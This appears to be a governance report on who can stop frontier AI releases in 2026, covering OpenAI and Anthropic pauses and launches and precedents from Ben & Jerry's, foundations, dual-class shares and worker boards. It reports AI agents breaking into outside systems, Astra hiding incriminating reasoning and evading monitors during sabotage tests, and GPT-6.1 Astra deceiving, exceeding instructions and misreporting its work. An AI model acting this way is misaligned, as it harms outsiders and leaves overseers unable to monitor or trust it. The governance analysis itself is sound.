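### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including large software and security companies. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix their products before similar models became widely available. It set no date for a general release.

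Anthropic wrote in its report on the model's tests that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Readers may therefore learn little about a particular launch from a company's safety framework. Anthropic presented the restriction as the company's choice and did not name the person who made it.

Anthropic gave up sales to the public by restricting the model and offered participants up to $100 million of free use, but a company interested only in profit might have done the same. If criminals had used the model against a bank, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and lost customers. The organisations that received access were also the kind that buy AI services in large quantities, so the free use may have helped win their business.

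### OpenAI's training pause in August

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped using its research clusters to run advanced models that could execute code or reach the internet. It then allowed work to resume case by case under new controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold as well. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

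OpenAI reported that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring takes up this computing power for as long as the models are in use.

The pause also led OpenAI to adopt a standing rule for smaller stops. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Employees can therefore stop a suspicious run without waiting for the chief executive, although nobody outside OpenAI can check how often they do.

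Nobody has publicly identified the person who ordered the larger pause. OpenAI published its statement under the company's name, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the changes to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic had argued nearly the opposite in February. However, a two-week pause tests OpenAI's promise much less than a six-month pause would.

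A profit-seeking company would probably have paused too. In the earlier release example, a three-month delay costs $2.4 billion, so a two-week pause at the same rate would cost about $370 million. If an accident would cost the company $20 billion, the pause would recover its cost by lowering the chance of an accident by just under two percentage points. OpenAI had just learned that its agents could attack other companies, so a pause could plausibly have reduced the risk by that much.

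Members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website. Another accidental attack could therefore have led to stricter rules for the whole industry.

Helen Toner, who was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. According to Axios, she thinks pacing AI means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. A commenter on *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, an online discussion of Altman's statement, brought up the company's finances. A company short of money might welcome a reason to train less, but that does not explain why OpenAI also added expensive monitoring.

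### The restricted launch of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had come to that conclusion the previous night, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed Astra's development and told the White House that it would delay the release. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack.

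OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra was Critical. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI nevertheless judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later, four weeks after the first warning.

Several results favoured OpenAI. In one simulation based on the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get past its safeguards, while Sol refused 59%.

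Other results were worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI pointed out that it had found this evasion mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

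When OpenAI launched Astra, it at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. It also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. For customers who used the model through their own software, a flagged task would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Businesses that wanted an agent to work unsupervised for hours would have disliked this.

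In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, and then rated and released Astra under the old version. OpenAI added strict safeguards during those weeks, but it chose them while preparing the launch, when it had the most to lose from setting the standard too high.

Neither OpenAI's statement of 1 September nor its safety overview names the person who accepted the remaining risk or mentions a review by the SSC. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated.

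The four-week wait for Astra is weak evidence that the nonprofit's mission changed OpenAI's decision, because a company run only for profit could well have chosen the same launch. Vetted access let OpenAI sell the less dangerous abilities widely while reducing the risk that a criminal would use the more dangerous ones. In the earlier comparison of five controllers, a limited release suited all five better than a delay.

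### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

In late September, OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributed the pause to an agent that had got around restrictions during a training run. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents involving government websites. OpenAI gave no end date and promised to resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

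Days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had improved in some ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard. But these gains did not make up for its deception and tendency to exceed instructions. It also tried to use external tools when this could create safety risks.

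Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision but did not say she had made it. The framework allows Altman to designate her to make such decisions, but no public account shows whether he did.

OpenAI lost the revenue from a planned October launch and did not estimate the amount. It promised further models, but did not present them, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna as direct replacements for the planned release. Customers did not get the upgrade but could keep using their existing models.

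OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it went beyond its instructions and misreported its work. Customers would notice GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, but they would be much less likely to notice that a model's reasoning was harder to monitor, which mainly increases a risk to everyone else.

Shareholder primacy predicts this pattern, but that doesn't prove OpenAI was thinking of its customers. A committee that cared only about safety might have made the same two choices, because GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor in most tests and GPT-6.1 had become more deceptive. There would be clearer evidence of the mission's influence if OpenAI shelved a popular model because staff could no longer monitor it.

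Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI could have lawfully released the model in the United States without any agency's approval. The public had to rely on OpenAI to run the right tests and act on the results.

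### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack led Anthropic to examine about 141,000 records from evaluations of its own models, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about who can stop an AI developer. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Anthropic announced its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and, for several weeks, paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies saw these environments as a source of the problem. A model trained in them can learn to get its reward by cheating or doing harm, and may behave the same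 way elsewhere.

These pauses covered only part of Anthropic's work and dealt with a fault that had already harmed outsiders. Investigations had traced the incidents to miscommunication with the evaluation partner and badly configured test environments. Fixing these problems would cost less than another break-in, so a profit-seeking company with competent lawyers would have done much the same.

Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pre-training is harder to explain by liability, since Amodei denied that an incident had caused it. The company pays for its computing power whether or not it uses it. But it could use the capacity to serve customers in the meantime, and its shares rose that day, so the delay may have cost less than it appeared to. Even so, it is the best example from 2026 of a developer slowing down without an immediate threat to its business. Because Amodei announced the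 delay himself, the person responsible is easier to identify than in OpenAI's cases.

| Decision in 2026 | Known duration | Person publicly named as decider | Would a profit-seeking company have done it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Open-ended | None | Probably |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | None | Very probably |
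| OpenAI delays and restricts GPT-6 Astra | Four weeks, then limited access | None | Probably |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | Open-ended | None | Probably, if brief |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | None | Probably |
| Anthropic pauses risky training environments | Several weeks | None | Very probably |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training | At least until January 2027 | Amodei announced it | Uncertain |

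### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

How well OpenAI's advisers can judge a model depends on the staff who test it. In December 2025, the company advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical work under its framework, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

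OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two sides largely agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, but disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

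The Next Web argued that no single team could now see all the risks together, which matters because one model can combine several. For example, an agent that can improve AI systems and break into computers may be more dangerous than separate reports on each ability suggest. Jain oversees all three leaders, which partly answers the objection, and specialists may test models better when they work beside other experts in their field. But this makes the company depend more on Jain, who also has to explain its release decisions in public.

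Several people with experience of this work had also left. Axios lists Agarwal, Joshua Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems, among the recent departures. New managers can follow written procedures but will find it harder to recognise a warning that resembles one from two years earlier.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since given six external researchers this access, according to The Korea Times. Anthropic also plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years on a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand independent assessment of AI. Accenture will contribute another $1 billion. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors give them narrower access than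 its critics wanted.

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine how it trains a model as well as test the finished product, and they can compare what staff tell the board with the original results. This access might have been particularly useful in May 2026, when OpenAI's staff failed to understand the first warning signs of the Hugging Face attack.

Amodei has compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that it lacks three things that make bank supervisors effective:

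- The bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it.
- The supervisor can move in known steps from a question to a warning and then to an order.
- The supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product.

An evaluator who can only publish a report has none of these. One proposal would pay evaluators from a fund shared by all developers and give a supervisor a contractual right to stop certain actions, including starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting agents operate outside a secure test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, who therefore could not dismiss them.

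The proposal involves a tradeoff, because a lower threshold for intervention would stop more dangerous work but also interrupt more safe work. The supervisor would still depend on the company's staff for information, and a developer could withdraw from the contract to avoid an expensive stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept these limits and expect lasting supervision to require a law. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions and might gain if companies adopted their ideas.

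Giving evaluators access may become less useful as models improve. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers developers' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design. He argues that disclosure works well for a simple system that a company keeps secret, but less well for a model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour. An evaluator of such a model could see everything the company sees and still reach the wrong conclusion. The ratings are one person's judgement, but OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra point to the same difficulty.

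### Applying the "Who Can Say No?" test

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every developer who inside the organization can stop a model's training or release, and who outside it can do anything if they disagree. They accept an answer only if the developer names a person, gives a date and a number that others can check, and either describes a stop that someone has used or tested or admits that nobody has used or tested one. A committee or job title is not enough, because nobody can then ask a particular person why the model went ahead.

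| Who might say no | Named person | Date | Checkable number | Stop used or tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Altman, unless he designated someone | Framework of April 2025 | None published | Yes, if leadership shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| OpenAI's SSC | Zico Kolter, as chair of a committee | Agreement of October 2025 | Two formal requests for delay | Yes, by Kolter's testimony |
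| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Amodei and Kaplan | Policy of February 2026 | None published | Yes, for training |
| Anthropic's board | Directors known, but no single decider | No date for a power to stop releases | None published | No known case |
| Google DeepMind's governance body | None | Framework of February 2025 | None published | No known case |
| Outside evaluators | Some organisations known | Commitments of September 2026 | Six researchers at Anthropic | No power to stop |

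None of these fully passes. The SSC comes closest because Kolter has testified publicly about how it used its power, but he did not name the models or say how long they were delayed. His testimony also qualifies the paper's claim that no laboratory has described an outsider who can stop anything, though Kolter is only partly an outsider because he is a director of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group.

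The test shows whether someone has the power to stop a model, but little about how well they would use it. A chief executive could pass by publishing their name and one past cancellation, then approve every dangerous model. The number of stops can also mislead, because frequent stops may mean either that a supervisor is alert or that the company keeps producing unsafe models. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore give more weight to how many decisions changed after someone objected.

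They also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A developer would commit in advance to finishing certain checks before the next step. Had OpenAI followed such a rule, the unexplained behaviour in May might have delayed the tests that led to the July attack. That would have required someone to classify the behaviour as serious enough to need an explanation, and in May nobody at OpenAI did.

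## What older companies with similar structures show

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find only one precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They count only companies whose mission guardians choose their own successors, can override investors, and pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. This excludes Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors, and the chocolate company Hershey, whose controlling charity depends on the company's profits.

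Critics usually say that mission guardians give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody. In what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what their mission requires.

### How Ben & Jerry's guardians lost

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To secure the deal, it agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have an 11-member board, including nine independent directors who would choose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finances and operations.

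For two decades Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disputes in private. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. In July 2021, the board decided over Unilever's objections to end sales in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would let the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, expire at the end of 2022. Israeli law barred him from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories.

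The directors tried to end Zinger's licence. He sued, and at least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by transferring ownership of the rights he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The board sued Unilever and settled that December. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian growers and to give $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. The two sides soon disagreed about which groups should get the money, and the board sued again in 2024.

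In December 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors. The limit counted past service, so Mittal and two others had to leave. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the parent company had appointed.

The brand's charitable foundation later joined the lawsuit, saying that Magnum had stopped funding it. Magnum replied that it was committed to funding the foundation and that its governance changes complied with the merger agreement (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed major parts of the case against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Co-founder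 Ben Cohen still sees the company's "heart and soul" at stake (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

### What two failures can prove

Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back. The table lists the harm they see in each case and a reason to doubt it.

| Who or what suffered | Harm | Reason for doubt |
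| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilever's investors | Almost $10 billion of share value lost in a very short period | Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time |
| Ben & Jerry's mission | Sales the directors opposed became permanent | The directors won money for causes they supported, after two decades of smaller successes |
| OpenAI's investors | The company nearly collapsed | Its valuation rose from about $86 billion in 2023 to $852 billion in March 2026 |
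| OpenAI's mission | Altman stayed, while most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers left | Some of them might have left anyway |

The financial harm to Unilever is the hardest to measure. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) puts the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, but rising commodity prices were also hurting its profits. Its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after both the boycott and a failed takeover bid. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes, though the main events are on the public record.

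Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which included sustainable farming and charity. If so, the directors failed at something they had no mandate to attempt, and the original mission suffered less than the phrase "double trouble" implies. Another danger, then, is that guardians who answer to nobody can redefine their mission. This danger may be greater at OpenAI, because "benefits all of humanity" is much vaguer than the 11 social priorities in Ben & Jerry's governing documents.

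OpenAI is an uncertain example of guardians acting for safety, because the reasons for Altman's dismissal remain contested (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had motives other than safety, but argue that the damage was the same.

Two cases can show that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely, but predict that few companies will copy the arrangement. Gioino reports that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not adopt it at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

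In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Fried and Reiter. She compares what Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promise with what they do, and finds that their structures cannot withstand financial pressure, especially before a stock-market listing. Both kinds of failure could occur at one company, if its guardians gave way for years and then overreached in a single dispute.

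In their May 2026 paper, Fried and Reiter prefer guardians whom a large majority of investors can dismiss. Anthropic's investors had that power at the time, but the company's founders and employees have apparently held it since the listing, so it no longer clearly protects outside investors.

The Ben & Jerry's case does apply to AI in one important respect, because guardians in both settings need other people to carry out their decisions. Ben & Jerry's staff reported to a chief executive chosen by Unilever, and OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. If guardians block a project at an AI developer, its engineers may also take the work to a rival.

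The Ben & Jerry's case is a poor guide to decisions that must be made quickly or could cause irreversible harm. Unilever had 17 months to reverse the decision between the announcement and the end of the licence. An AI developer may have days to decide on a model, and cannot recall one after releasing its weights. If guardians wrongly block a model, they can approve it a month later, so failing to block a harmful model may be much worse than blocking a safe one. Ben & Jerry's also had a rich parent company. A guardian who frightened investors away from an AI developer could leave it unable to pay for its next model or the staff who test it.

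### Foundations that depend on profits

Foundations control several large Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The foundations typically hold most of the votes and spend their dividends on research or other charitable work. Agency theory predicts that such companies will perform badly, because people at the foundation can't keep the profits and so have no personal reason to watch the managers.

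*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen with other companies listed there. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well on accounting profits, company value and risk-adjusted share returns. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than companies with other kinds of owner.

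Foundation ownership may not have caused all of this. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the foundations started with stronger companies. Companies also commonly disappear through takeovers, which a foundation can refuse.

A company's survival isn't evidence that it kept the public safe either. Carlsberg has sold beer since 1847, but we can't tell from its age how much alcohol has harmed its customers. Low debt is more relevant, because a company with small interest payments can more easily postpone a product. But the studies did not examine whether foundation-owned companies postponed dangerous products.

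Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's investors should take little comfort from Novo Nordisk, because the Novo Nordisk Foundation depends on the company's profits to fund its work. In October 2025, most of the company's independent directors agreed to leave after a dispute with the foundation, which wanted faster change on the board while the company was losing ground in obesity drugs. The foundation used its power quickly, but for commercial reasons, which supports Fried and Reiter's view. The OpenAI Foundation also gains from its company's profits, but its mission may require it to give them up.

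Hansmann and Thomsen found in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) that Danish foundation-owned companies did better financially when the foundation kept its distance from management, for example by having different people on the foundation's and the company's boards. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, but the Danish evidence suggests that a foundation can oversee a successful company without this overlap.

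Hershey's history shows a risk of relying on attorneys general to oversee charities that control companies. In 2002, the trust that controls Hershey for the benefit of a children's school planned to sell its stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because of the likely harm to the local community, and the trustees gave up. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. An attorney general can therefore stop trustees who control a company, but may put local voters ahead of the people the charity exists to help. This risk applies to OpenAI because its nonprofit is meant to benefit all of humanity, while the attorneys general who oversee it answer to voters in California and Delaware.

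Different needs for capital also limit the comparison. A mature brewer can pay for most of its growth from profits. When Carlsberg wanted to make larger acquisitions, its foundation changed its own charter in 2007 so that it could own a minority of the shares and still keep most of the votes. AI developers need to raise money much more often, and each time investors can ask for changes to the company's structure.

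### How founder control ages

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, compares American companies that had supervoting shares with similar companies that had only one class of share. After adjusting for size, the companies with supervoting shares had higher market values on average when they listed. This premium disappeared about six to nine years later and then tended to become a discount.

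One explanation is that a founder's vision is most valuable early on. Another is that founders sell shares over time while keeping their votes, so they lose less money from their own mistakes. Selection may also explain part of the early premium, because investors are most willing to accept weak voting rights when they already admire the founder.

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) concludes that supervoting shares should expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected with the founder vote to extend them. Bebchuk and Kastiel do not expect founders to give up control voluntarily. Suppose giving all shares equal votes would raise a company's value by $10 billion. A founder who owns 10% of the stock would gain $1 billion, but would refuse the change if being in control were worth $2 billion to them, even though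 shareholders as a group would benefit.

This reasoning applies directly to Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic, none of which has set a date for its founders' control to end. However, the valuation studies measure what founder control is worth to shareholders, and a founder who gave up profit to protect strangers could lower the share price while doing what a safety advocate would want.

A time limit on founders' control would also work too slowly for AI. If Anthropic's founders had accepted a ten-year limit when the company listed, they would have kept control until November 2036, but Paul Christiano puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years. When the limit expired, power would pass to ordinary shareholders, who may care less about safety than the founders do. At Meta, for example, a child safety proposal would probably have failed in 2026 even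 without Mark Zuckerberg's votes.

### Workers on German boards

German law gives employees a third of the supervisory board seats at many companies with more than 500 workers, and half at those with more than 2,000. The supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers but does not run the business. Where employees have half the seats, the chair can break a tie, and shareholders normally choose the chair.

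Economists have long worried that workers with this power would demand higher wages whenever a company bought new equipment, so owners would invest less. Comparing companies with and without worker directors is a poor test of this, because the two groups also differ in size and industry. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) instead compares companies founded before and after a change in the law. Smaller stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 generally had to keep giving workers a third of the board seats, while those founded later with fewer than 500 employees were exempt.

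Older companies may own more equipment because they are older, so the study also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules did not change on that date. Suppose stock corporations founded just before the date own equipment worth €13 million on average, and those founded just after it own €10 million. If the figures for limited liability companies are €11 million and €10 million, age accounts for €1 million of the difference and worker directors for the other €2 million.

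The figures in that example are invented, but the real estimates are in the same direction. Companies with worker directors had more capital, in total and per worker, and outsourced less of their production. Worker directors did not raise a company's wages relative to other companies, and had no clear effect on profitability, debt levels or the cost of borrowing. Jäger and colleagues suggest that board seats may let workers bargain over investment, or help workers and the company communicate and cooperate over many years.

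The result gives less reason to fear that investors would abandon an AI developer that gave employees board seats. Some reason for concern remains, because the German companies in the study were small and did not have to raise billions of dollars every year. Unlike most German workers, AI staff also own valuable shares, so directors they elected might favour an early release.

Employee directors could still give a board information that managers leave out. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and a director elected by staff could have raised the warning with the whole board. Employee directors with a third of the seats could not have stopped the tests alone. They would also need to hear about problems between meetings, since a supervisory board may meet only a few times a year.

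Employee seats on a board do not guarantee that a company will protect outsiders. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted installing software that cheated emissions tests in about 11 million diesel cars. Workers' representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony had 20% of the votes, but most people who breathed the extra pollution had no representative there. *The Bug at Volkswagen* (Elson, Ferrere and Goossen, 2015) attributes the scandal partly to this mixture of employees, politicians and a controlling family, who had priorities other than strict oversight.

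### Public benefit corporations on the stock market

In February 2021, Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed American company to convert to a public benefit corporation (PBC). About 99% of the votes cast were in favour. The change posed little risk to investors, because Veeva's stated purposes were to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs, and a software company can usually do both while making money. An AI developer may have to choose between its mission and releasing a very profitable model.

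Listed PBCs have produced little law on how directors should balance profit against a public benefit, and Fried and Reiter found no Delaware decision that explains it. Directors may have avoided lawsuits by balancing the two well, or shareholders may see little chance of winning. Either way, a developer's directors have no precedent to consult when they disagree about a release.

PBC status is also fairly easy to give up. Since 2020, Delaware has by default required only a majority of the voting shares, rather than two-thirds, to convert to or from a PBC. The online marketplace Etsy never became a PBC. In 2017, after an activist investor demanded changes and the company replaced its chief executive, Etsy let its certification as a socially responsible business lapse because renewal would have required it to become one. OpenAI Group is better protected against this kind of pressure because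 it cannot change its mission without the Foundation's approval.

There is little evidence that the benefit corporation form changes what companies do. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, found that fewer than one in ten benefit corporations had published the reports their states required. Most of the companies studied were small and private, so a listed AI developer with many lawyers would probably do better. But a report published on time may still omit important test results. Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, doubt that the form can stop directors from maximising shareholder value.

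Directors of an AI developer have the same freedom to give up profit as Veeva's directors. But Veeva's record cannot show how directors would use that freedom if a delay cost billions of dollars and rivals were about to launch. Veeva can also usually fix a faulty product after customers complain, while an AI developer may have to act before anyone outside the company has seen the danger.
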